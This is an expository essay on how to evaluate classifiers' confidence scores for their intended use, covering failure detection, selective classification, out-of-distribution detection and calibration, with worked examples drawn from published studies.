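# Evaluating Failure Detection and Confidence Scores for Their Intended Use

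## What confidence scores are used for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as one of ten kinds of object, or a loan application as "will repay" or "will default". All classifiers in practical use make mistakes, so engineers often give each prediction a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. The rule that produces the score is called a confidence scoring function. A bank might decline to act on predictions with low scores, a hospital might send them to a radiologist, and a medical app might display the score as a probability. These uses require different properties, so a score that is good for one can be poor for another. Anyone who evaluates a confidence score therefore has to know its intended use, meaning the decision it will inform, who makes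 that decision, and the consequences of mistakes.

In most uses, the system accepts a prediction if its score is at or above a threshold and withholds it otherwise. To test such a system, an evaluator takes cases with known classes and gives each prediction a failure label of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A wrong prediction does little harm if the system withholds it, but one that scores at or above the threshold is a silent failure, which reaches the user with no sign that it is doubtful. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) opens with this danger, using the example of a diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a human.

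### Where the scores come from

Neural classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class, with the numbers summing to one. The softmax baseline uses the highest of these numbers as the confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, noted that the idea had been neural-network folklore for years. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as the standard baseline.

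Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept dropout on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the outputs. The confidence score can then be either the highest averaged probability or the negative of the spread between runs.

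A learned confidence score comes from a model trained to produce it. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) objected to the softmax baseline, which uses the classifier's largest output as the confidence score, because that output is high by construction for errors as well as for correct predictions. Their network, ConfidNet, is added to a trained classifier and estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, since the true class is unknown at test time.

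### Ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and an evaluator sorts them from highest to lowest confidence score. The predictions ranked 3, 8 and 10 are wrong.

| Rank | Failure label | Coverage if the system accepts down to this rank | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/5 |
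| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1/7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2/8 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 3/10 |

Coverage is the share of cases whose predictions the system accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. With the threshold between ranks 7 and 8, the system accepts seven of ten cases, so coverage is 0.7. One of the seven, at rank 3, is wrong and is the only silent failure. Selective risk is therefore 1/7, or about 14%, compared with 30% for the classifier with no threshold. Plotting the last column against the third gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve need not rise steadily, because after the error at rank 3, each correct prediction lowers the risk until the next error.

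Coverage and selective risk belong to one chosen threshold, which engineers call a working point. The failure AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Here there are seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Two correct predictions stand above the error at rank 3, six above the error at rank 8, and all seven above the error at rank 10. That is 15 pairs in the right order, and a failure AUROC of 15/21, or about 0.71. A score that carries no information about correctness gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. (The name comes from the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Doctors and engineers know the ordinary AUROC as a measure of how well a classifier separates the sick from the healthy; the failure AUROC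 asks how well a score separates the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.)

### The decisions that follow from a score

The oldest use, which researchers have studied since the 1950s, is to withhold doubtful predictions and leave those cases open. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver in time to take over. Corbière and colleagues mentioned a back-up system with other sensors, or simply an alarm. The system can mistakenly accept a wrong prediction, as at rank 3, or withhold a right one, as it does with rank 9 when it accepts only the top seven. How bad each mistake is depends on the case, and sometimes nobody can quantify it. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave up on trying to do so because they saw no sensible way to put a figure on the disengagement of an autopilot.

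A reviewer with limited time can open only a fixed number of cases, and she uses the score to choose them. Gal and Ghahramani gave the example of a post office that passes hard-to-read zip codes to a human sorter. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a banker who reviews the loan applications that the model finds difficult. If the banker has time for three of our ten cases, she gets ranks 8, 9 and 10. She corrects two errors, reviews one correct prediction, and never sees the error at rank 3. A mistake in this use is reviewing a correct prediction while a wrong one goes unread. When cases arrive one at a time, they can't all be ranked before she starts. The usual remedy is to set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out data, but if new cases score lower than those did, the banker gets more files than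 she can read.

Other users start from an error limit. A laboratory may accept automated readings provided that no more than 5% of them are wrong. It then needs a threshold that accepts as many predictions as possible while staying within the limit. In the example, a limit of 15% allows seven predictions. A limit of 10% allows only two, because the confident error at rank 3 raises the selective risk to one third, and it never again falls below one seventh. A poorly chosen threshold can let the error rate exceed the limit or, less visibly, reduce coverage more than necessary. Geifman and El-Yaniv built a procedure that takes the user's limit and looks for a threshold that satisfies it with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they set a limit of 1% error and measured 0.92% on separate test images, with 79% of the images accepted. At a limit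 of 5%, the system accepted 96%. Their guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same source as the sample used to set the threshold, which a laboratory with a new scanner could not take for granted.

Pugnana and colleagues formulate the reviewer's problem and the error limit as separate optimisation problems. The first minimises selective risk while keeping coverage above a floor, and the second maximises coverage while keeping selective risk below a ceiling. The same scoring function can be used for both. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which trains a classifier and its selection rule together for a set coverage, notes that a known technique converts such a model into one that controls risk. The two problems still need different tests, because a benchmark that reports risk at 80% coverage does not show how much coverage the laboratory can achieve within its 5% limit.

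When a system shows the score to a user as a probability, the user makes the decision and takes the number at face value. Predictions with a stated confidence of 0.8 should then be right about 80% of the time, a property called calibration. A score can rank cases well without being calibrated. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average softmax probability of the predicted digit was 91%. That figure would be absurd as a probability shown to a user. Yet a real digit scored higher than a noise image in about 90% of pairs, so the same score was useful for filtering out noise. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can also report a more modest figure to a patient, the selective risk at the threshold in use. In the ten-prediction example,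 this would be one in seven for everyone whose prediction the system accepted, so it would not distinguish the patient at rank 1 from the patient at rank 7.

The noise images belong to another use, rejecting unfamiliar inputs, where the operator wants to know whether the classifier should handle an input at all. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) notes that engineers have little control over what reaches a system after release, and that networks give confident predictions even for irrelevant or unrecognisable images. Its method builds on the softmax baseline by widening the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The system makes a mistake when it gives a known label to an object of an unknown class, or when it rejects an ordinary input. Evaluators need a second label for this use, the outlier label, which is 1 if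 an input comes from outside the training distribution, whatever the model predicts for it.

Finally, researchers compare scoring functions to decide which method to develop further or recommend. They usually do this before anyone has chosen a threshold, so summary measures are popular, such as the failure AUROC, or the AURC and the AUGRC, which average a form of risk over all coverages. The mistake to avoid is choosing a scoring function that does worse than its rival in the application. Suppose a rival score for the same ten predictions puts the three errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8. Five correct predictions rank above each error, so the failure AUROC is again 15/21 and the two scores tie. With the rival, the banker with three slots would catch one error instead of two. A laboratory with a 10% error limit would prefer the rival, because it could accept five predictions instead of two. At a 15%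 limit it would prefer the original score, which would let it accept seven predictions while the rival would still allow only five.

Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 selective classification methods on 44 data sets, where earlier studies had covered at most seven methods and ten data sets. They measured each method's error rate on accepted predictions, whether it achieved its target coverage, whether it rejected some classes more than others, and how it behaved on unfamiliar data. They found no clear winner, and most differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant. They concluded that the best method depends on the user's objectives.

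### Four research traditions

Research on confidence scores has developed in four largely separate fields. Misclassification detection tests whether a score separates a classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images, and the score is evaluated against the failure label. The usual measures are the failure AUROC and the area under a precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to how rare the errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported failure AUROCs of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100. ConfidNet also comes from this field.

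Out-of-distribution detection mixes the ordinary test images with images from another source and measures how well the score separates the two. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel took the outside images from a collection of scene photographs and obtained an AUROC of 95%. This AUROC uses the same formula as the failure AUROC but replaces the failure label with an outlier label, so the 95% figure measures something different from the 93% figure.

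Selective classification treats the classifier, score and threshold as one system that can answer "don't know". Papers usually report the selective risk at a given coverage, or the coverage at a given risk. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) plots accuracy against coverage, which is the risk-coverage curve upside down. This field is the closest of the four to the decisions a bank or laboratory makes, but a published result at 70% coverage is of limited help to a user who needs 95% coverage.

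Predictive uncertainty quantification, the field Monte Carlo dropout belongs to, is concerned with whether a model's probabilities are meaningful in general. It usually measures this with the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the true class, and the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Both measures depend on ranking and calibration at once, and both need a full set of class probabilities, so they can't evaluate other kinds of score, such as a distance to the training data. The evaluation can also differ widely from the use that motivates a method. Gal and Ghahramani used post offices and nuclear power plants to motivate theirs, then compared it with its competitors by log-likelihood and by the size of its prediction errors on regression tasks. These are reasonable measures of a predictive model,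 but they don't show how many letters a human sorter would have to read.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the four fields and found that their papers open with nearly the same statement of purpose. According to this statement, neural classifiers may fail silently when the data change, so critical tasks such as diagnosis or driving require detecting wrong predictions. The wording is Jaeger and colleagues' own, and it fits some papers less well than others. Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted fewer errors at high coverage and did not start from changed data. Still, the papers do share a motivation, and Hendrycks and Gimpel apply it to both of the problems in their paper, which begins with silent failure and then sets two problems with two different labels.

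As a result, researchers seldom compare methods that have the same stated goal. Jaeger and colleagues point to ConfidNet and two other learned scores, one from selective classification and one from out-of-distribution detection. The three are similar in concept and technique, but nobody had compared them because each was evaluated with its own field's baselines and metrics.

### The demand for a stated purpose

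Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that research on confidence scores should come with "a clearly defined use case" and a protocol that directly reflects it. A paper that claims to catch a classifier's errors should use the failure label, and one that claims to provide probabilities for people to read should test calibration. In a passage that Pugnana and colleagues quote, the European AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to reach a level of accuracy that is appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose".

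Developers of scoring functions could fairly object that they cannot know how people will use their work. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax baseline on images, text and speech without a particular user in mind. Ten years later, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used a close equivalent, the size of the classifier's margin, in the same role when studying how to flag misread chest X-rays. If developers of general methods had been required to specify a hospital and a reviewer's weekly hours, they would have had to make up those details.

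I think the objection defeats only the strictest reading of the demand.

An author who doesn't know who will use a score can still say what kind of decision it is meant to support. Traub and colleagues distinguish between deploying a system and developing a method. Someone deploying a system has a threshold and should test at that threshold. A method developer has no threshold and should measure performance across many, much as medical researchers use the ordinary AUROC to compare diagnostic tests before any clinic has fixed a cut-off. The developer could say, for example, that the score is for ranking predictions by their chance of being wrong, at a threshold that the user will choose. For that purpose, the outlier label is the wrong measure of success, and the score doesn't need to be calibrated.

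Some authors have stated the intended use of their evaluations without much trouble. Corbière and colleagues say they focus on relative measures and leave to others the search for a threshold that meets a user's error limit. Pugnana and colleagues restrict their benchmark to methods that minimise risk at a set coverage, so the results apply to readers with a fixed number of reviewers, while those with a fixed error limit have to look elsewhere. If a developer knows that some coverage levels are irrelevant, for example because no hospital would run the system below half coverage, Traub and colleagues suggest leaving that range out of the average.

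## Detecting wrong predictions and detecting unusual inputs

Many tests of confidence scores measure whether a score picks out unusual inputs, on the assumption, only partly true, that those are the inputs a classifier gets wrong. Retraining the classifier can change which inputs it gets wrong, but whether an input is unusual depends only on the input and the training data. The table counts the four combinations of correct or wrong prediction and usual or unusual input for an invented test of 1,000 images, 100 of which come from a new camera whose pictures look different from the training images.

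| | Prediction right (failure label 0) | Prediction wrong (failure label 1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar image (outlier label 0) | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Shifted image (outlier label 1) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Suppose a perfect outlier detector flags the 100 images from the new camera and nothing else. Its AUROC for detecting outliers is 1, but it catches only 40 of the 140 failures (29%) and discards 60 correct predictions. The error rate among accepted predictions falls from 14% to 11%. This is better than flagging 100 images at random, which would catch about 14 failures. But a hospital that took the perfect AUROC to mean that the detector catches its classifier's mistakes would still accept 100 wrong predictions.

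A perfect failure detector also scores poorly on an outlier benchmark. Suppose it gives the same low score to all 140 wrong predictions and the same high score to the other 860. Its failure AUROC is 1, but its outlier AUROC is 0.64. The perfect outlier detector, if it also gives only two scores, has a failure AUROC of 0.61.

### One stated goal and another test

Jaeger and colleagues argue that research on out-of-distribution detection mostly states one goal and tests another. Their argument has five steps:

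1. Most papers in the field start from a classifier with a defined task, and they give the detection of its wrong predictions as their main purpose.
2. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the classifier that made it.
3. The papers then evaluate their methods against an outlier label, which does not depend on the classifier.
4. The two labels disagree on some inputs, so a good result on one does not establish a good result on the other.
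5. The papers do not justify the substitution.

The argument against using unusual inputs as a stand-in for wrong predictions doesn't apply to a paper that aims to keep unfamiliar inputs away from a classifier, so each paper has to be checked separately. The argument is hard to answer when a paper does aim to detect wrong predictions. A stand-in makes sense when the real target is hard to measure, but failure labels are usually easy to get. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers already have labelled test sets and can run the classifier on them.

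The outlier and failure labels disagree most under covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label among the trained classes. It is often unclear which of these inputs are outliers. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and brightened the images in steps. Its accuracy was 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3, and 38% at 4. Labeling outliers requires choosing the factor at which an image becomes one, while the failure label depends only on whether the prediction is wrong. If images at factor 2 count as outliers, a good outlier detector rejects four correct predictions at that brightness for every wrong one.

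Human annotators don't settle the matter either, because images that look strange to people aren't necessarily hard for a network. Guérin and colleagues offer one unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. This could help an operator notice that a system is getting worse over time. But the definition applies only to sets, so it can't be used to decide which single image to reject, and it again depends on the classifier's errors.

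An outlier benchmark also penalizes low confidence scores on familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. In the invented test, a scoring function that gave low confidence to the 100 familiar errors would have a worse outlier AUROC than one that gave them high confidence. Developers who tune their methods on such a benchmark are therefore selecting for silent failures on familiar images.

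### The correction for new classes

The failure and outlier labels agree more often under new-class shift, where the unusual inputs belong to none of the trained classes. A classifier of cats and dogs can't be right about a frog, so every outlier is also a failure. The labels then disagree only on familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose the 100 unusual images in the example show unknown classes, so the test has 800 familiar images classified correctly, 100 familiar images classified wrongly and 100 images of unknown classes. Evaluating with the outlier label penalises scores that flag the familiar errors. Evaluating with the failure label avoids this but mixes familiar errors with unknown classes, which is unhelpful if the aim is to study unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues propose removing the familiar errors from this test, so that the two labels agree on all 900 remaining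 images.

The corrected test measures only how well a score separates new classes from predictions that deserve acceptance. It can't show how the score treats the images it removes. Two scoring functions could get identical results on the remaining 900 images even if one places the 100 familiar errors below the threshold and the other places them above it. A user of the second function would face 100 more silent failures. The corrected test also makes the classifier look better than it is, since 11% of the remaining predictions are wrong, compared with 20% of the original 1,000. Jaeger and colleagues test familiar images separately, so readers can see how a score handles the removed errors if they look at both results.

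### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured the disagreement between the labels on real data. They studied runtime monitors, which reject unsafe predictions while a system is running. They paired each of three sets of familiar images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers) with nine sets of outliers. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, small alterations designed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios.

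They then simulated a perfect outlier detector by reading off the outlier labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Even for new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The shares were lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

The 93% figure depends heavily on how many outliers the test contains. When the outliers come from new classes, a perfect outlier detector catches every outlier but none of the classifier's errors on familiar images. With n outliers, m familiar images and an error rate e on the familiar ones, it catches a share n/(n + em) of all failures. If the classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and half of the test consists of outliers, the share is 95%. If only 1% of the inputs are outliers, as might happen in a well-run factory, the share drops to 17% with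 the same detector and classifier. A benchmark that is half outliers therefore makes outlier detection look much more protective against errors than it would be where outliers are rare.

Guérin and colleagues also tested whether scoring monitors on outliers identifies the best one for catching errors. They compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios with a statistical test for paired results, once using the outlier label and once using the error label, and got different patterns. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the values that training images produce inside the network and rejects any image whose values fall outside them. It caught the largest share of failures, but the share of outliers it caught did not stand out. One limitation is that the other five monitors need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the one that gave the best F1 score (a combined measure of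 how many targets a detector catches and how many of its alarms are right) without studying how an operator would find it.

Changing the target also led Guérin and colleagues to rethink how a monitor should be built. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, as examples of normal input. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those 127 are poor examples if the monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions. Leaving such images out raised the average share of failures that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%. The share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test detected a slight decline. The gain is small, but a developer who thinks only about outliers would have no reason to look for it.

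None of this justifies dropping outliers from the tests. Guérin and colleagues recommend including them in tests that use the failure label, which they say researchers rarely do.

### When the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs

Some users want to know whether an input is unfamiliar. The outlier label is then the right thing to predict, but the usual scores may be poorly suited to predicting it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise what lies outside them. Some methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. Others measure how far the input's features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, lie from those of the training images. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from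 a different distribution.

Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. After it reached 95% accuracy, they showed it images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A common distance measure separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks.

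Failures are easy to find in networks with two or three classes, so the results on larger models matter more. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, against three sets of outliers. When they set the threshold of the softmax baseline to accept 95% of the familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average. On images of striped textures, several uncertainty scores did little better than guessing.

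Models can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so models are uncertain which one to name. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when comparing these photographs with outliers from new classes. This uncertainty is a fault in an outlier detector but often appropriate in a failure detector, because a model choosing among several plausible answers is more likely to give one that the test counts as wrong.

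A language example shows how much the assessment of a detector depends on whether it is meant to catch unusual inputs or wrong predictions. Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the model also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a second collection whose sentences come from image captions. This is a complete failure as outlier detection. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so a user who only wants to avoid errors would want the system to accept any SNLI pair that the model judges correctly.

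To estimate how much a better method could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tried, its AUROC on a hard set of new classes was more than five points below perfect. Real detectors did considerably worse. Much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers in question, and the useful features differed from one set of outliers to the next. These results support a more moderate conclusion than the paper's title: large models often hold the information needed to recognise an outlier, but a detector can't pick out the relevant part until someone specifies the outliers.

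Training on examples of outliers has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters or mice. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered the classifier's accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. A benchmark that labels only whether each image is an outlier would measure the improvement but not the additional wrong predictions.

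One way to detect unusual inputs is to model the familiar data and flag inputs that have a low probability under the model. The model that best describes the familiar data is not always the best detector of a particular kind of outlier, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar values and outliers are both normally distributed with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2 respectively. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because −2 gets the same score as 2. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the data very badly, but larger values then always get lower scores, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92.

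The clearest case for the outlier label is anomaly detection without a classifier. A factory may want to find damaged parts on a conveyor belt without sorting the parts into classes. There are no predictions, so there can be no failure label, and Jaeger and colleagues exempt such problems from their criticism. The outlier label also fits when the decision depends on the input, regardless of whether the prediction is right. A medical device approved only for adults, for example, should reject a child's scan even when its diagnosis would be correct. Here the evaluator can specify which inputs fall outside the approved use, which is much safer than treating every image from another data set as an outlier.

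### Two scores and two thresholds

A deployed classifier may misclassify familiar inputs and may also receive unfamiliar ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes one score for whether the input is familiar and another for whether the prediction is correct. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds.

They evaluate such a system with two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. Precision is the number of familiar images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly, divided by the number of accepted images. Recall is the same number divided by the number of familiar images. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which here equals twice that number divided by the sum of the accepted and familiar image counts.

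DS-AURC extends the AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. In DS-AURC, coverage is the share of familiar images that the system accepts, not the share of all cases. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage.

Both measures count every accepted outlier as an error, even if the prediction is right. In the test with the new camera, a system that accepts exactly the 800 correct familiar predictions has an F1 of 1,600/1,700, or 0.94. A system that also accepts the 60 correct predictions on shifted images has an F1 of 1,600/1,760, or 0.91. The second system scores lower, although it is more useful and every prediction it accepts is correct. This does no harm in the tests that Li, Sha and colleagues ran, because their outliers belong to new classes. Under covariate shift, however, DS-F1 and DS-AURC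 would penalize systems for accepting correct predictions, which is the problem that the failure label was meant to solve.

The table gives some of their results for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The near outliers are photographs of other everyday objects, and the far outliers include digits, textures and scenes. F1 is multiplied by 100 and AURC by 1,000. KNN measures an input's distance to the closest training images in the network's feature space, and Gram detects unusual correlations among the network's internal values.

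| Score | F1, near | F1, far | AURC, near | AURC, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 202.59 | 368.07 |
| KNN alone | 67.10 | 57.47 | 220.78 | 347.05 |
| Gram alone | 53.23 | 46.09 | 536.12 | 548.61 |
| Softmax baseline with KNN | 67.67 | 58.26 | 197.30 | 334.68 |
| Softmax baseline with Gram | 67.42 | 59.16 | 201.14 | 313.08 |

Adding a second score helped noticeably with far outliers but hardly at all with near ones. Gram was poor by itself, but of all the scores paired with the softmax baseline, it gave the lowest far-outlier risk. On ImageNet, the best second score reduced the far-outlier AURC from 98 to 77, while the best F1 rose by less than one point.

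Li, Sha and colleagues prove that two scores can't do worse than one on these measures. If one threshold is so low that every input passes, the system behaves as if it had only the other score, so the best pair of thresholds is always at least as good as the best single threshold. The consistent advantage of two scores, which they present as support for their approach, is therefore no evidence for it. Only the size of the gain is informative, and the relevant comparison is with the better of the two scores alone, which in the table is usually the softmax baseline.

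One of their additional results doesn't fit the definition. They report a DS-F1 of 67.46 for near outliers with the softmax baseline as the correctness score and a method called VIM as the familiarity score, but 47.25 with the roles reversed. The system accepts an input only when both scores pass, so swapping the roles should make no difference. The lower figure is also below what the softmax baseline achieves alone. The implementation presumably searches the two sets of thresholds differently, and anyone adopting the measure should check this first.

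A more general concern is that DS-F1 uses thresholds chosen on the same test set it is computed on. An operator has to fix the thresholds beforehand, so the operator's F1 on that test set can't exceed the DS-F1. An experiment by Li, Sha and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images as familiar and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then tested the system on other CIFAR-100 images with handwritten digits as outliers.

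| Scores used | F1 with thresholds fixed beforehand | F1 with thresholds chosen on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct, an outlier score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The DS-F1 is 31.9, almost a quarter higher than the 26.0 an operator would have obtained. The advantage of using two scores over the better single score also shrinks, from 1.6 points to 1.1.

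The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from choosing thresholds on the test set, because the outliers changed as well. Fitting only two thresholds to thousands of images should add little by itself. Most of the gap probably arises because thresholds suited to CIFAR-10 photographs were far too strict for digits. The best softmax threshold in the pair was 0.927 on the first set of outliers and 0.371 on the second. The researchers could have separated the two effects by choosing thresholds on one half of the digits and testing them on the other. Still, 26.0 is the more realistic figure for an operator who can't know which outliers will arrive, and a paper proposing two thresholds should report this kind of figure next to the maximum.

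## Ranking predictions and stating probabilities

The system in that experiment used the best softmax thresholds, 0.927 and 0.371, only to divide a ranked list. Halving every softmax score along with the threshold would not have changed which images it accepted. A doctor who reads 0.927 beside a diagnosis treats it as a probability and expects about 93 in 100 such diagnoses to be right. She needs the scores to be calibrated, whereas the system only needs them to rank images well, and a score can have either property without the other.

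### Definitions

Ranking quality is how well a score places correct predictions above wrong ones. The failure AUROC measures it, and only the order of the scores affects the result. Calibration concerns their values. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t, a share t of the predictions with that score are right:

P(prediction is right | score = t) = t

Test sets rarely contain many predictions with exactly the same score, so evaluators usually estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of right predictions, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

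ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

In the ten-prediction example, suppose the top five scores fall in one bin and average 0.9, while the bottom five fall in another and average 0.7. Four of the top five predictions are right, and three of the bottom five. The average score exceeds the accuracy by 0.1 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.1.

Bins can hide miscalibration, as Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, point out. Suppose 100 predictions have a score of 0.91 and 99 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.99 and only 91 are right. If all 200 share a bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, and the estimated ECE is 0. Yet every score is off by 0.08, and the failure AUROC is 0.29, well below chance. (In small samples, random variation within bins can instead make the estimate too high.)

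### Why neither property implies the other

If a classifier is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But every correct prediction ties with every wrong one, so the failure AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can remove errors without removing every prediction.

An ideal score is 1 for every right prediction and 0 for every wrong one. Halving it leaves the ranking perfect, but predictions with a score of 0.5 are now always right, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.45.

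A score that ranks predictions perfectly and is also perfectly calibrated must be 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one. Perfect ranking places all correct predictions above all wrong ones, so no correct prediction shares a score with a wrong one. Calibration requires each score to equal the fraction of predictions with that score that are correct, which is then either 1 or 0. As Jaeger and colleagues note, the softmax baseline cannot meet this requirement, because the highest of k class probabilities is at least 1/k, or 0.5 with two classes.

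### Measures that combine the two

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave the true class. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the true class and 0 for the others) over all classes, then averages over cases. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

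The expected value of any proper scoring rule splits into a calibration error and a second term called refinement, a result that *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) traces back to 1973. The split is easiest to see when the Brier score is applied to a single question, whether the prediction is right. Let s be the score, let r be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the share of right predictions among those with score s. Then

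E[(s − r)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the uncertainty about correctness that remains once the score is known. The table applies this to the classifier that is right 90% of the time.

| Score | Failure AUROC | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
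| Always 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.09 | 0.2925 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |

The constant 0.9 has a better Brier score than the halved ideal score (0.09 versus 0.225, where lower is better), and a better log-likelihood too. Yet a reviewer could use the halved score to find every error, while the constant would not help her find any. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) warns that predicting the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes the general problem as information loss that occurs when a model compresses an input into a score and that calibration curves cannot reveal.

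Refinement is similar to ranking quality but not the same. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes refinement as how much of the variation in the outcome the model's output captures. A confidence score of 0 for right predictions and 1 for wrong ones has perfect refinement because it captures all of that variation, but its failure AUROC is 0.

With more than two classes, the usual versions of both measures also depend on probabilities that are not used in the confidence score. Suppose two models classify an image of a dog as "cat", each with a predicted probability of 0.6. The first gives "dog" a probability of 0.35 and the second gives it 0.01. Their confidence scores and failure labels are identical, but the negative log-likelihood is 1.05 for the first model and 4.61 for the second.

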